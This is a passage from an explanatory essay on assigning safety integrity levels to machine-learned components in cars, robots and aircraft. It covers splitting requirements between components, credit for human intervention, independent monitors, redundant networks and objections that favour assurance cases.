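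### Reducing the level that the component needs

Designers can also arrange the system so that the learned component needs a lower level, and Lohn lists several ways to do this for cars. Designers can split an ASIL D requirement between two independent ASIL B components. They can also lower the ASIL itself by giving a person the chance to intervene, which makes a failure more controllable, or by restricting an automated car to dry, sunny regions, which reduces its exposure to the situations in which its camera does worst.

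Human intervention is the least dependable of these grounds for assigning a lower level. Braband and Schäbe write that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Boeing also relied on pilots to intervene when it rated MCAS. A designer who claims credit for human intervention should therefore have to test it with realistic failures and representative operators.

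Two of the proposals from 2020 also let a separate system guard the learned component. In one of Morikawa and Matsubara's concepts, an independent monitor takes over the original SIL, and the learned component needs only ordinary quality management. The monitor's developers can then meet the level with familiar methods. Braband and Schäbe conclude that developers can avoid an extensive assessment of the AI only if it isn't relevant to safety or if a simpler system takes full responsibility for safety. Morikawa and Matsubara rate the monitor concept best for difficulty and worst for hardware cost. As with the obstacle detector, it works only where a simple rule is enough.

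Another of their concepts uses three or more differently designed networks, by analogy with a rule in ISO 26262 that lets developers ignore three independent hardware faults occurring together. They gave it the worst total score of the five. The analogy is also weak, because heavy smoke can make all the networks fail at once.

### Objections to levels for AI

Some researchers would drop integrity levels for learned components altogether. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that rules which choose safety measures according to a SIL "can hardly be adopted" for machine learning. It proposes assurance cases instead, in which a developer gives a structured argument that a particular system is safe, with evidence for each step. ISO/PAS 8800 later adopted part of this approach for cars by requiring an assurance argument, but it kept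 ASILs.

Braband and Schäbe had already objected that the draft of UL 4600, an American standard that requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles, explained what developers have to argue but not how. An assurance case for the robot's camera would need a claim such as "the camera misses fewer than one person in 40 million", and writing it down doesn't reduce the number of test entries needed to support it. But missing evidence is easier to see in an assurance case than in a certificate with a SIL on it, because a reviewer can ask what supports each step of the argument.

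*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) accepts that software developers meet a SIL by applying increasingly rigorous techniques, but argues that this method is hard to apply to AI because nobody can quantify novel and nondeterministic failures as engineers have done for control systems. The objection is strong for a general-purpose model whose users can ask it anything, since no operational profile exists from which to draw test cases.

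The objection is weaker for a camera with one task in one kind of room. The paper compares AI with control systems, but engineers usually quantify only the hardware failures of those systems. A tester can count a camera's mistakes, which is practical at a rate of one in 1,000 but not near one in 40 million. Near that lower rate, the draft for aviation forbids the component, and the sensor method depends on an assumed distribution.
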